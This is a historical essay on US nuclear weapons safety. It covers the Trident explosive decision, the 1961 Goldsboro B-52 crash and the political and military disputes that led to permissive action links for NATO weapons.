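The decision not to use insensitive explosive still depended on the premise that the danger was negligible. The officials who made it judged the explosive's safety advantage to be "relatively minor, to the point of insignificance", because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. Drell and colleagues were less sure. The warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, and the Navy had chosen a propellant for that motor that can detonate. If a loading accident set it off, fragments might hit a warhead in several places at once. One-point safety does not guarantee that such a warhead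 would produce no nuclear yield, because the criterion assumes that the detonation starts at a single point. A propellant that is almost impossible to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

The Trident base in Kings Bay, Georgia, was not completely isolated either, since Jacksonville is 55 kilometers away. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper from CISAC, Stanford University's arms control center, estimates that a worst-case release of plutonium at the base, with the wind blowing toward Jacksonville, would eventually cause between 5 and 3,300 cancer deaths. This estimate covers only the consequences of an accident, and the Navy could reply that such an accident was extremely unlikely.

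Redesign could sometimes satisfy an objection about readiness, as Sandia tried to do when it moved the Army's sensing switches from re-entry to launch, but it could not give the insensitive explosive more energy. The Navy's objection could weaken, however, if the country changed what it wanted the missile to do. Drell and colleagues pointed out that arms control might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and that a safer Trident with a lighter load could fly even farther than the existing one.

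By then the warhead was in production, and changing it would be expensive. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, found that safer missiles and warheads would have only minor effects on operations, but would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests. The United States had stopped testing in 1992. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, argued that the weapons the country planned to keep were already fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion. It favored a cheaper approach to the remaining plutonium risk, arguing that the best way to reduce it was to change how the services operated and deployed the weapons and to retire more of them.

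## The 1961 Goldsboro bomber crash

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and lost two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The main danger was that a bomb would fire in the ordinary way, with nobody left on the aircraft to order it. One-point safety was a secondary issue.

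Two Sandia reports from the following month reconstruct what happened inside the bombs. Bickelman, an engineer who went to the site, wrote *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland wrote the other, a detailed analysis of the safety devices. In 2021 the Department of Energy released Bickelman's report for the first time, along with a version of the other report that had far fewer redactions. The National Security Archive published both in 2022.

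### From a fuel leak to a breakup

The bomber came from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, and was refueling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from its right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off his excess fuel. The leak then became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot still had control, so the base told him to come in over land. He first practiced the landing at about 10,000 feet, as was normal, to check how the aircraft handled. During this run the bomber apparently lost part or all of a wing, and he ordered the crew out. Five of the eight men survived.

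The survivors reported that when they left the plane, both bombs were still aboard and all the switches were on safe. Air Force headquarters and the Atomic Energy Commission had approved the rules for the flight, which required a sealed lock on each bomb rack, seals holding the cockpit arming controls on safe, and safing pins in the bombs. As far as anyone could tell, the crew had followed these rules.

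### What each bomb did

A Mark 39 started its own electrical system as it fell. Safing pins held the arming rods in place, and on a real mission the crew would pull the pins from the cockpit with a lanyard. When the bomb dropped away, the rods would come out and start a battery and a timer. Other switches sensed the fall, and the timer eventually started a second, high-voltage battery. The impact would then fire the weapon, but only if an arm/safe switch inside the bomb was set to "arm", which was supposed to require a signal from the cockpit.

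| Step | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Came out during the breakup | Came out during the breakup |
| First battery | Started | Started |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open, for unknown reasons |
| Timer | Finished | Ran for 12 to 15 seconds, until the bomb hit the ground |
| High-voltage battery | Started | Did not start, because the timer had not finished |
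| Arm/safe switch | Stayed on safe | Impact turned the indicator to "arm" but broke the contacts |

Weapon 1 parachuted down and landed upright in a field, its nose 18 inches deep in the soil and its parachute hanging in the trees. It had gone through the whole sequence of a deliberate drop except the arm/safe switch, which Bickelman credits with preventing an explosion.

Weapon 2 left the aircraft much lower, probably at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, and hit the ground at high speed. It made a crater nine feet across, and people at the site first assumed that its conventional explosive had detonated at a single point. The parts they dug up over the next week showed that it had not. They never recovered the bomb's second stage, which is still buried deep under the field.

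Jack ReVelle, a lieutenant in the bomb disposal team, recalled decades later that when the diggers found the bomb's arm/safe switch, his sergeant told him it was "on arm". The examination at Sandia showed that the impact had turned the indicator and torn the switch's moving parts off their shaft, but that the contacts had never reached the armed position. The bomb would not have fired even with the switch properly armed, because its high-voltage battery was dead. It was therefore much further from a nuclear explosion than the other bomb, which looked almost undamaged.

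### An aircraft that did the crew's work

The safing pins were meant to make arming depend on a human decision, because someone in the cockpit had to pull a lanyard to remove them. The lanyard ran from the pilots' compartment to the bombs, and it pulled tight as the fuselage came apart. The pin holes in weapon 1's casing were undamaged, so Bickelman concluded that the pins had slid out much as they would have if a crewman had pulled them.

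The lock on the bomb rack did not help either. Searchers found weapon 2's rack almost intact, with the pins of its release mechanism in place and a large piece of the aircraft still attached. The lock may have worked perfectly, but it could not keep the bomb in the aircraft once the aircraft broke apart.

After that, the battery, the timer and the switches that sensed the fall would work the same way in an accident as in an attack. They protected a bomb very well on a runway or in a truck, where nothing resembles a long fall, but offered almost no protection for a bomb already at 9,000 feet, because any accident that released it would also cause a long fall.

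The Joint Chiefs' 1958 reasoning about "four separate control mechanisms" was flawed because a single event can operate several of them. For example, if each mechanism had a one in 100 chance of operating by accident, and the four were independent, all four would operate together once in 100 million times. But if one event operates three of them, the chance that all four operate during that event is one in 100.

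### Alteration 197

A modification that eliminated the lanyards, Alteration 197, had existed since January 1960. It replaced the arm/safe switch with one that also kept the first battery from starting while the switch was on safe, so the bomb no longer needed the pins. Both bombs at Goldsboro had received three other alterations, but not Alteration 197.

Nothing suggests that SAC had resisted the modification. General Power had wanted to get rid of the lanyards since at least February 1959, and the National Security Archive notes that the modification program was under way when the bomber crashed. Seven weeks later another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, and its Mark 39s had been modified. Bickelman doesn't explain why the two Goldsboro bombs had not been, but the most likely reason is that the work was moving through a large stock of bombs and had not reached them.

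Somebody did, however, accept the risk of flying unmodified bombs in the meantime. Stevens records that, after the crash, the remaining unmodified Mark 39s came off deployment until they had the alteration. The same step was possible in 1960, though it would have left fewer bombs available. SAC instead doubled its airborne alert to 12 flights a day nine days before the accident. The unmodified bombs may have kept flying for the sake of readiness, or because people thought the lanyards were a minor problem, since a bomb whose pins came out still had its arm/safe switch.

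De Montmollin and Hoagland no longer thought it minor. They wrote that the pins "cannot be relied upon to prevent initiation of the fuzing sequence" in such an accident, and wanted the alteration on every bomb in this family that flew on airborne alert.

With the new switch, weapon 1 would probably have fallen without either battery starting. But the alteration only partly solved the problem. At Yuba City, the first battery in one of the modified bombs started anyway, probably because the impact caused a short circuit that bypassed the new switch. The alteration also added a function to one switch instead of adding a second switch. If a stray current had moved that switch to "arm", the modified bomb would have been no safer than the old one.

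### The switches in the cockpit

The T-249, a control box in the navigator's compartment, sent the signal that armed a bomb. Carlson had described it in 1959 as almost universal on nuclear bombers. Safety specialists thought it made arming a bomb too easy. According to Carlson, the Air Force was planning to put the box under lock and key, and another proposal was a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm.

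The result was the T-380, a consent switch for a second crew member. Stevens explains that the Air Force mounted it in the cockpit, away from the first crew member. The Goldsboro bomber already had one. The switch built two-person control into the aircraft's wiring and reduced readiness very little, because a crew with hours of flying ahead had time to turn it.

In a 1987 review of the safety program for Sandia, R. N. Brodie concluded that the bomb would have exploded on landing if someone had armed weapon 1 by mistake earlier in the flight. A consent switch makes such a mistake much less likely because one person's carelessness is not enough to arm the bomb.

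It is less clear whether the cockpit switches had any effect during the breakup. The National Security Archive credits the T-249 with preventing the explosion, but the switch that Bickelman credits was inside the bomb. He could not establish the position of the cockpit controls, which were in one of the most badly burned parts of the wreck, so he inferred from the state of the bombs that the controls had been off.

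A switch in the cockpit also protects a bomb only against signals that pass through the cockpit. A long wire ran from there to the bomb bay, and current from another damaged circuit could reach the wire beyond both switches. The switch in the bomb needed only ordinary direct current, which aircraft use for many purposes, and Brodie asked how anyone could argue that such current would never reach it in a severe accident. In 1962 a wiring fault did bypass the same type of aircraft switch. Sandia later addressed this weakness with strong links, which respond only to a unique signal.

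### "One simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch"

That phrase comes from an October 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia. Jones wrote that this switch was all that had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The memo became famous when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it and *The Guardian* published it. KVPR (2013), a California public radio station, also reported it.

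Jones was correcting a popular account of the crash that had greatly exaggerated the yield of the bombs. Even so, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports, he counted three of one bomb's four safety devices as having failed. He found it "credible" that a short circuit during a bomber's breakup could send current down the line that armed the bomb, which could have caused a nuclear explosion. He concluded that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

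Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had said something similar at a January 1963 meeting of Defense and State Department officials. According to the notes, he described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". He was arguing against giving NATO's commander advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so a frightening example helped his case. The February 1961 findings on Goldsboro do not show that any two wires nearly touched, but he did describe the right kind of failure, a stray connection to the arming line.

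The other interpretation also began at Sandia. Bickelman wrote in 1961 that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner". He called the arm/safe switch the primary safing device, and it had worked. On this view, Jones's count is unfair because a timer that runs while a bomb is falling is working as intended. A bomb that a crew deliberately jettisons on safe should go through most of the same steps and then lie harmlessly on the ground. Of the devices Jones counted, only the pins had clearly failed to stop something they were meant to stop.

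This is a good argument, and the wider record seems to support it. The Department of Defense points out that no accident with an American weapon has produced even a partial nuclear detonation. The claim that the bombs were "unarmed" deserves less weight. Chuck Hansen's accident list describes them as "without nuclear capsule", but *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* also notes that they were most likely sealed-pit weapons, which have no removable capsule.

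The two readings hardly differ on the facts. The safety system worked, and in a midair breakup it consisted of one switch. They differ on how trustworthy that switch was, and the crash provides little evidence on this. The arm/safe switches in both bombs stayed on safe until impact, but two successes in two trials are statistically compatible with a switch that fails three times in four.

Better evidence comes from a 2010 Sandia film, in which one of the laboratory's engineers said that switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in some 30 other incidents. This shows that the fault was real, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long.

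### Counting near-detonations

Official accident categories are of little use for judging how close an accident came to a nuclear explosion. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser explains that the Pentagon's term "Broken Arrow" covers events such as an unauthorized launch, a jettisoned weapon, a fire, an explosion or a release of radioactivity. The official list has 32 of them, all from roughly 1950 to 1980. The category describes what happened to a weapon but not how much protection against a nuclear explosion remained. A bomb whose switch went to "arm" in an undamaged aircraft might not appear on the list.

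A more useful measure is the chance of a nuclear explosion given everything that had already gone wrong. For weapon 2 this was practically zero. For weapon 1 it was the chance that its arm/safe switch would be on "arm", either because of an earlier mistake or because the breakup sent current to it. A switch operated in those 30 or so other incidents, but none involved a crash of this kind, and the switch did not operate at Goldsboro. A disaster required such a crash and an operated switch on the same flight. That would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated, but an aircraft breaking apart can easily produce stray currents that could operate the switch.

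Whether the danger was negligible depended on how likely the switch was to arm in a breakup. SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties by 1961, so a rough estimate of the rate is one such breakup per 6,000 flights. At 12 flights a day, if the switch had a one in 100 chance of arming in a breakup, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion would be about 0.7 percent a year, or 5 percent over seven years. If the switch had a one in 10,000 chance of arming, the seven-year risk would be about 0.05 percent. The breakup rate is based on a single crash and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and SAC soon had better switches than the one in weapon 1.

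An officer who trusted the switch could still call the lower figure negligible, at least compared with the risk of losing the bomber force to a surprise attack. But he could no longer justify that conclusion by multiplying the small chances of separate failures, as the 1958 reasoning had. He needed evidence of how one switch would behave in an aircraft that was breaking apart, and until he had it, the higher figure was just as defensible.

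The accident gives mixed support to the belief that trained people and rules were protection enough. The crew's discipline probably prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, because they had followed the rules and kept the switch on safe. But they had bailed out before the bombs separated from the aircraft, and from then on only the hardware could prevent an explosion. SAC kept flying armed bombers on airborne alert for another seven years, until one crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

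## Allied aircraft, the 1960 congressional inspection and the first coded locks

The switch that worked at Goldsboro guarded against accidents, but not against a pilot who armed a bomb on purpose. By 1960, some of the pilots sitting on runways with American nuclear bombs were from allied countries. A congressional visit to their airfields led to the coded lock known as the permissive action link (PAL). The Joint Chiefs argued that the lock would reduce readiness, and some of the politicians who had asked for it later made the same argument.

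### American bombs under allied aircraft

During the 1950s the United States supplied its NATO allies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and sent warheads to Europe to go with them. The West German and Italian governments did not object or ask when or how anyone might use the weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, about 500 warheads were in Europe for allied forces, split roughly between strike aircraft and battlefield weapons. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave that figure at a meeting recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). He conceded that the government had done things in the wrong order, selling the allies the aircraft and missiles and then feeling obliged to provide the warheads.

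American law did not let the allies have the warheads themselves. *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, written in about 1960 by James Ramey, the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes what Congress thought it had agreed to. When Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to allow more cooperation with allies, officials testified repeatedly that no complete weapon or nuclear component would pass to another country or leave the custody of American forces. The Defense Department also led the committee to understand that Americans would keep the nuclear components apart from the aircraft or missile.

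This was easy enough while the weapons were in a guarded store. But on quick reaction alert the bomb had to be on the aircraft already, and "custody" came to mean that an American was standing near it. That American was a soldier or an airman, since the older dispute over civilian custody was nearly finished. By fiscal year 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission still held less than 10 percent of the stockpile, according to the custody paper Belk enclosed with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

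For the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, the Defense Department adopted a "2 key" system, in which an American officer held one of the keys needed for launch. Because the American warhead sat on a foreign-owned missile, Ramey thought the United States had joint custody at most. The joint committee officially learned of the arrangement only when it asked. The department kept the system classified as secret even after newspapers printed photographs of it.

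Newspapers also carried a readiness argument, which Ramey suspected had come from inside the administration. In March 1960 a Baltimore paper reported that weapons assigned to the allies had to be ready for instant use, and that "precious time" might be lost arming them if only Americans could have custody. The story suggested changing the law, but the administration never asked Congress to do so. Ramey conceded that there might be good operational reasons for the new arrangements, but he thought the government should have explained them to Congress before it acted.

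### The lone sentry

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee of the joint committee toured NATO bases. The group included a member of the Atomic Energy Commission; Congressman Chet Holifield, who soon became the joint committee's chairman; and Harold Agnew, head of the weapons division at Los Alamos, who was the committee's scientific adviser on the tour.

Agnew's best-known story from the trip is about a foreign pilot sitting in an alert aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Accounts differ on whether some of what the visitors saw was in Germany or Turkey, and the story has probably been embellished in retelling.

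The committee's record supports the substance of this account. Holifield described the tour to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said that the United States had, for all practical purposes, turned custody over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". The law did not define "custody". It used the terms "transfer" and "possession", and Holifield thought that in some cases the United States had given up possession and kept only the fiction of it.

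The committee worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist parties. It also feared what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers would seize the weapons and a sentry could do little to stop them. The subcommittee recommended electronic devices to strengthen custody and command. It also wanted better communications, because one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, in Paris.

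Kennedy received the subcommittee's report early in 1961. The National Security Archive notes that he wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of the weapons to allied forces.

### A switch for demolition charges

Sandia had already built the device Agnew had in mind, but to prevent accidents. Environmental sensing devices respond to a launch or flight, but atomic demolition munitions undergo neither because soldiers carry them into place and leave them there. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented an electromechanical switch that instead closed on a particular signal from outside the weapon. Stevens points out that the signal was a code only in a loose sense, because nobody had designed it to be secret.

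Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had described the switch to Agnew in 1960, in a routine briefing about new safety components. After seeing the alert aircraft, Agnew realized that the switch could also serve as a lock. An ally who took the aircraft and the bomb would be unable to set the bomb off if the signal were known only to Americans. Holifield recalled that the party discussed this with the Atomic Energy Commission when it got home, and that the laboratories started work and promised a device quickly.

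Sandia had therefore developed much of the hardware before any military user asked for it. Stevens thinks this was typical of the laboratory and a large part of its success. An officer in Europe might have viewed it less favorably, since civilians had produced a lock for weapons he was responsible for firing.

### Stern's interlock and the Joint Chiefs' reply

On 22 March 1961 Marvin Stern, an assistant director of research and engineering at the Pentagon, sent Gilpatric a memorandum proposing a mechanical or electronic "interlock" that would keep a weapon inert until someone with the key released it. The Joint Chiefs replied in papers dated nearly two months later. John Pender, a lawyer at the State Department, compared the memorandum with the reply in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961).

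Stern worried about local commanders as well as seizure by an ally. A commander who knew that his communications were poor might decide not to wait for orders and launch in response to an attack that had not happened. Another might wait for an order that never arrived, until the enemy had destroyed his weapons. An electronic interlock with its own communications would guard against the overeager commander and the disloyal ally. Pender thought it might also help the commander who was waiting, because a launch crew that could see headquarters had armed the warhead could treat this as a final alert or as the order to fire.

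The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Pender wrote that their premise "begs the question and actually poses a false issue". In principle he was right, since Stern's electronic interlock would have reduced unauthorized use and given a cut-off unit another way to receive its orders. But Stern admitted that it was some years away. The Joint Chiefs' claim was closer to the truth for the lock on offer in 1961, a mechanical version that engineers could build soon. It had no communications of its own, so it would not help a commander waiting for orders, and Pender thought it would not do much to stop an overeager one either.

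They concluded more broadly that all was well and no changes were needed. They held that operational readiness ruled out absolute security, so someone had to balance military needs against matters such as trust within NATO, American law and foreign politics. They evidently thought this was mainly their job. Pender proposed instead that the military say what readiness required, that other departments judge what sacrifices were acceptable in their own fields, and that the president settle any disagreement. He wanted this because American negotiators had found that the Italians kept asking whether the weapons were safe, and because he thought one accidental detonation could end the whole program or, if a commander mistook it for an attack, start a war.

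The tone of the Joint Chiefs' papers disturbed Pender most. They left him feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when and how they saw fit, and that commanders who believed they were under attack would fire almost automatically without waiting for the president. If Pender read them correctly, the military had a reason to dislike locks, though not one it could easily put in writing. A code held at headquarters would hinder only units that expected to have to act alone.

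Pender also saw that a lock would only partly address the legal problem, because the law was about custody and a lock stops people from using a weapon but not from taking it. A lock would remove most of the motive for taking the weapon, but he doubted that this would satisfy the joint committee.

### Two more studies and a change of name

In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Kennedy asked for urgent attention to the control of nuclear weapons in Europe. A task force under Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, was assigned to study the problem. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, relayed its preliminary findings in an October memorandum titled *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. The task force considered the existing safeguards against accidental detonation adequate. It recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, and said that "permissive links" would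 strengthen control and deserved priority, according to a summary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. Rusk thought the task force had not concentrated on the security of the weapons, and wanted the Defense Department to look further.

A Special Weapon Arming Committee conducted another study for the Pentagon in the winter of 1961–62. Stevens recalls that some studies in this period favored no hardware at all, because their members believed that guards and other security measures were enough. That position was reasonable for a well-guarded depot but weak for a runway guarded by a teenager with a carbine.

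During these studies the services insisted on a new name for Sandia's device, and the "Prescribed Action Link" became the "Permissive Action Link". Stevens calls the change subtle but critical, a sign of the arguments between civilians and the military. "Prescribed" suggests that somebody else has laid down what the unit may do, while "permissive" suggests that the device lets the unit act. The hardware stayed the same, and the new name may have been a simple way to make it easier to accept. Holifield still sometimes used the old name in September 1962.

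### Warheads before locks

The halt lasted a little over a year. In April 1962 the Defense Department asked Kennedy to approve about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces, which would roughly triple the number in Europe. Kennedy agreed and ordered that top priority go to fitting permissive links, beginning with the Jupiter missiles. Gilpatric and Bundy explained his decision to the joint committee on 1 May. But when Holifield asked about the timing, Gilpatric said the new warheads would go out before the links were installed.

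Kennedy also required that Turkish strike aircraft get no weapons for the time being, and that no NATO aircraft on quick reaction alert carry two-stage weapons, meaning hydrogen bombs. The ban on two-stage weapons covered American aircraft too, and Holifield later said that American alert units had to give theirs up. The committee objected to this. The administration had reduced the firepower of its own alert force, largely to avoid treating its allies differently from itself. This was a clear loss of capability that involved no safety device.

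Senator Henry Jackson told Gilpatric and Bundy that they were spreading weapons to new countries more than dispersing them. Bundy replied that the Soviet Union knew about the weapons and accepted that the United States had custody of them. But the officials preferred not to publicize the details of custody on alert aircraft until the permissive link had made it more effective, which suggests they were less confident in American custody than they hoped the Soviet Union was.

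### Wiesner's options

Kennedy then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what could be done and what it would cost. Wiesner reported on 29 May. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his memorandum and the order that followed.

Wiesner began by asking what the lock was for. He listed four possible objectives, each harder to achieve than the one before:

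1. Stop a single "psychotic" from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat.
4. Make sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already dealt at least partly with the threat of a lone psychotic, but that full protection against seizure would require further development. He asked how quickly the best available equipment could be installed in the weapons and judged what it would be good for, without choosing among the objectives. The equipment, he wrote, would give "further and probably decisive" protection against the psychotic and would certainly deter forces holding the weapons from using them without authority in a crisis or a battle. He left the legal question out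 of his review, although Kennedy's doubts had begun with it.

The Atomic Energy Commission proposed an electromechanical coded lock for most aircraft bombs and for longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take it would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap, as would shorter-range missiles and artillery shells. Nobody had a solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be deployed far forward.

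The commission costed five programs:

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including the British | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
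| IV | As III, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | As IV, plus US weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

The cheapest option would have covered the scene Agnew described, as it allowed for four alert aircraft in each allied squadron. General Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, reported 17 allied strike squadrons, which would make about 70 aircraft. Locks for every allied weapon would have cost $10.2 million. The largest program would have spent another $13.2 million, more than half its total, on weapons that American forces held themselves. Whether that money was well spent depended on Wiesner's objectives, because a lock on a bomb aboard an American carrier would guard mainly against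 misuse by an American crew rather than seizure by an ally.

### Giving the code to the unit

Some people feared that rushing new hardware into the weapons would make them less reliable. Wiesner answered that the equipment was simple and would not reduce a weapon's inherent reliability. He believed that people by then generally agreed with him about reliability.

The other fear was that the code would not arrive. He admitted that without it a locked weapon would be useless, and called this a problem of communication and management. In the simplest arrangement, a unit could receive its code wherever it could receive an order to fire, and it had to be able to receive that order "if any control is to exist". If circumstances demanded, the president could also release the combination to the American custodian at the site, which would restore the readiness that existed before the lock.

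Lemnitzer told the joint committee in September that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that he did not want American forces to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. But if the headquarters was gone, the order to fire would not have arrived either. His objection is sound only if the president had authorized a commander in advance to fire without a further order, or if the order got through by some improvised route but the code did not. The second case is quite plausible, since anyone can relay an order by voice, but only a few people hold the code and every digit has to be right.

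Wiesner's offer to release the codes meets the objection if, for example, tension rises for a week before a war and the president can act while the telephones still work. It doesn't help against a surprise attack, which is what quick reaction alert was for. Keeping the old readiness against surprise required leaving the combination with the custodian all the time, which Wiesner also allowed for.

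Either arrangement gives up most of the third objective, control over the weapons in a crisis or a battle. In effect, the lock would come off when a frightened commander was most likely to act on his own. How much is lost depends on how much of the danger comes in crises. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the units have the codes for two weeks a year, and that unauthorized use is 100 times as likely on each of those days as on an ordinary day. Ordinary days then account for only about 20 percent of the year's risk, so a lock that works only on ordinary days can remove at most about 20 percent of it. If every day were equally dangerous, the same lock could remove up to 96 percent.

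This calculation underestimates the lock in one respect, because it assumes that a released code gives no protection at all. An allied pilot or his superiors would still have to get the combination from the American custodian, which would be harder than driving past a sentry. The concession therefore gave up little of what the joint committee had asked for after its tour, but much more of the protection against American officers, who would have both the weapon and the combination.

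Releasing the codes would also be difficult to reverse. If a crisis passed without a war, the units would need new combinations before the locks were useful again. A president who knew this might delay releasing the codes, which would revive the worry about a surprise attack. The concession turned the conflict between control and readiness into a decision about timing, which the president would have to make with poor information and perhaps only once. That is still better than having no locks, because then the president could not make that decision at all.

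### Memorandum 160

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, choosing the largest program. The government would buy devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, then or later, for both American and allied forces. Kennedy asked the secretary of defense for an installation schedule at the earliest feasible time and told the Atomic Energy Commission to begin urgent research on more advanced links.

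The joint committee had wanted something narrower. Its members supported the links but wrote to Kennedy that it would be premature to put them in every weapon before anyone had experience using them. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He feared "operational obstruction or delay" on American ships, where he thought the links were unnecessary. He had in mind protection against saboteurs and spies, not a general "fail safe" device.

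Lemnitzer agreed that the links served a useful purpose in some places, a change from the Joint Chiefs' position of May 1961. But he warned against moving too fast, or at all, with weapons strictly in American custody, since foreigners could not get at them. He said "we can be disarmed in effect" by a rushed device. He and Holifield both relied on the risk premise, but they described a danger only from foreigners, while Wiesner's list had included "our own" forces. Neither man explained to the other why an American officer under attack, with bad communications, would be less likely to fire early than a Belgian or an Italian one.

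The Joint Chiefs submitted a schedule on 11 August, about two months after Kennedy signed the order, with no obvious attempt to delay it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, also ordered a study of communications from each weapon site to the European headquarters, and unannounced tests in which the headquarters sent the sites simulated release messages. Those links had needed checking since the committee found a base relying on ordinary telephone lines. Any authorized use of the weapons depended on them, with or without a lock, so the dispute over PALs probably improved readiness in this respect.

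Some of the military's complaints led to better hardware. Two Sandia technicians joined a military survey of NATO's weapons, and as a result the laboratory built and demonstrated a new device in six weeks. Lemnitzer's staff reported that Sandia was making rapid progress on devices that met more of the services' requirements.

The Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis that October. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's authorization. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the highest national priority. The plan was still changing in July 1964, a month before Wiesner's date for finishing. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a letter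 to Bundy from that month about a "modified installation" of the devices on various weapons.

### Batteries and resentment

Sandia did nearly all it could to speed up the first locks. Its engineers flew from Albuquerque to Washington for a series of briefings, carrying the equipment, which weighed about 25 pounds, as hand luggage on commercial flights. About seven months after the money became available, installation kits reached the Air Force units that had custody of the missiles. Smith and Cotter went to Europe to help officers there devise a system for managing and releasing the codes.

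Two other Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, took over from them and found that the locks' batteries and battery chargers were becoming unreliable. Wiesner had vouched for the lock inside the weapon, but a crew also needed working equipment outside it to enter the code. With the first type of lock, the crew had to enter the code on the ground, before committing the weapon to its target. A dead battery could therefore delay a launch even if the code had arrived and the weapon was working. The cost premise predicts this sort of failure, but the studies in Washington had focused more on larger failures, such as the loss of a headquarters.

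Flynn and Ives also met strong resentment among the troops. Stevens, who heard about it secondhand, credits the two men with calming some of it by staying on site, working with the crews on the faults and reporting them to the designers at home.

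## Safeguards adopted late or not used as intended

Under Wiesner's timetable, every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO should have had a lock by August 1964. Ten years later, during an armed conflict between two NATO allies, probably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no locks. Installing them took about two more years. As late as 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe relied on mechanical combination locks, which the Atomic Energy Commission had offered in 1962 as a stopgap.

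A safeguard can fall far behind schedule without anyone openly opposing it. A military service that dislikes a safeguard can refuse it, agree to it and then delay, install it in a way that stops nobody, or install a working device and bypass it in daily operation. Refusal and delay tend to leave evidence, such as letters and missed deadlines. Ineffective installation and bypass are harder to spot because the weapon still counts as equipped.

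### Refusal

In 1983, the Navy refused outright to use insensitive explosive in the Trident warhead. Its reasons were on record, so a congressional panel could challenge them seven years later.

It is less clear whether the military resisted the advanced locks. Kennedy's 1962 order had called for urgent research on them, and Sandia finished the work by about the middle of 1965. Stevens writes that the technology then went on the shelf "to await a customer", and the design team disbanded. He does not mention anyone turning the locks down. The country began hardly any ambitious new weapons between 1962 and the late 1960s, so there was little to put them in, and fitting them to existing weapons would have cost money and taken those weapons out of service for a time. The weapons in Europe were no better protected than if a general had rejected the new locks, but it would be wrong to call this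 resistance without evidence that a service was offered them and declined.

### Bombers and submarines

SAC's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines got coded control much later than the first weapons in Europe did. Kennedy's order covered only weapons for NATO commands, so neither delay violated it.

Coded switches reached the bombers by about 1976 or 1977, after officials had begun to take seriously the danger of an American crew acting without orders. The switches in the aircraft prevented the crew from releasing a bomb until a code arrived. A bomb could also have its own lock, but on the later B-1 bomber these locks were already open when an alert aircraft took off, and only the aircraft's switch still prevented the bombs' release.

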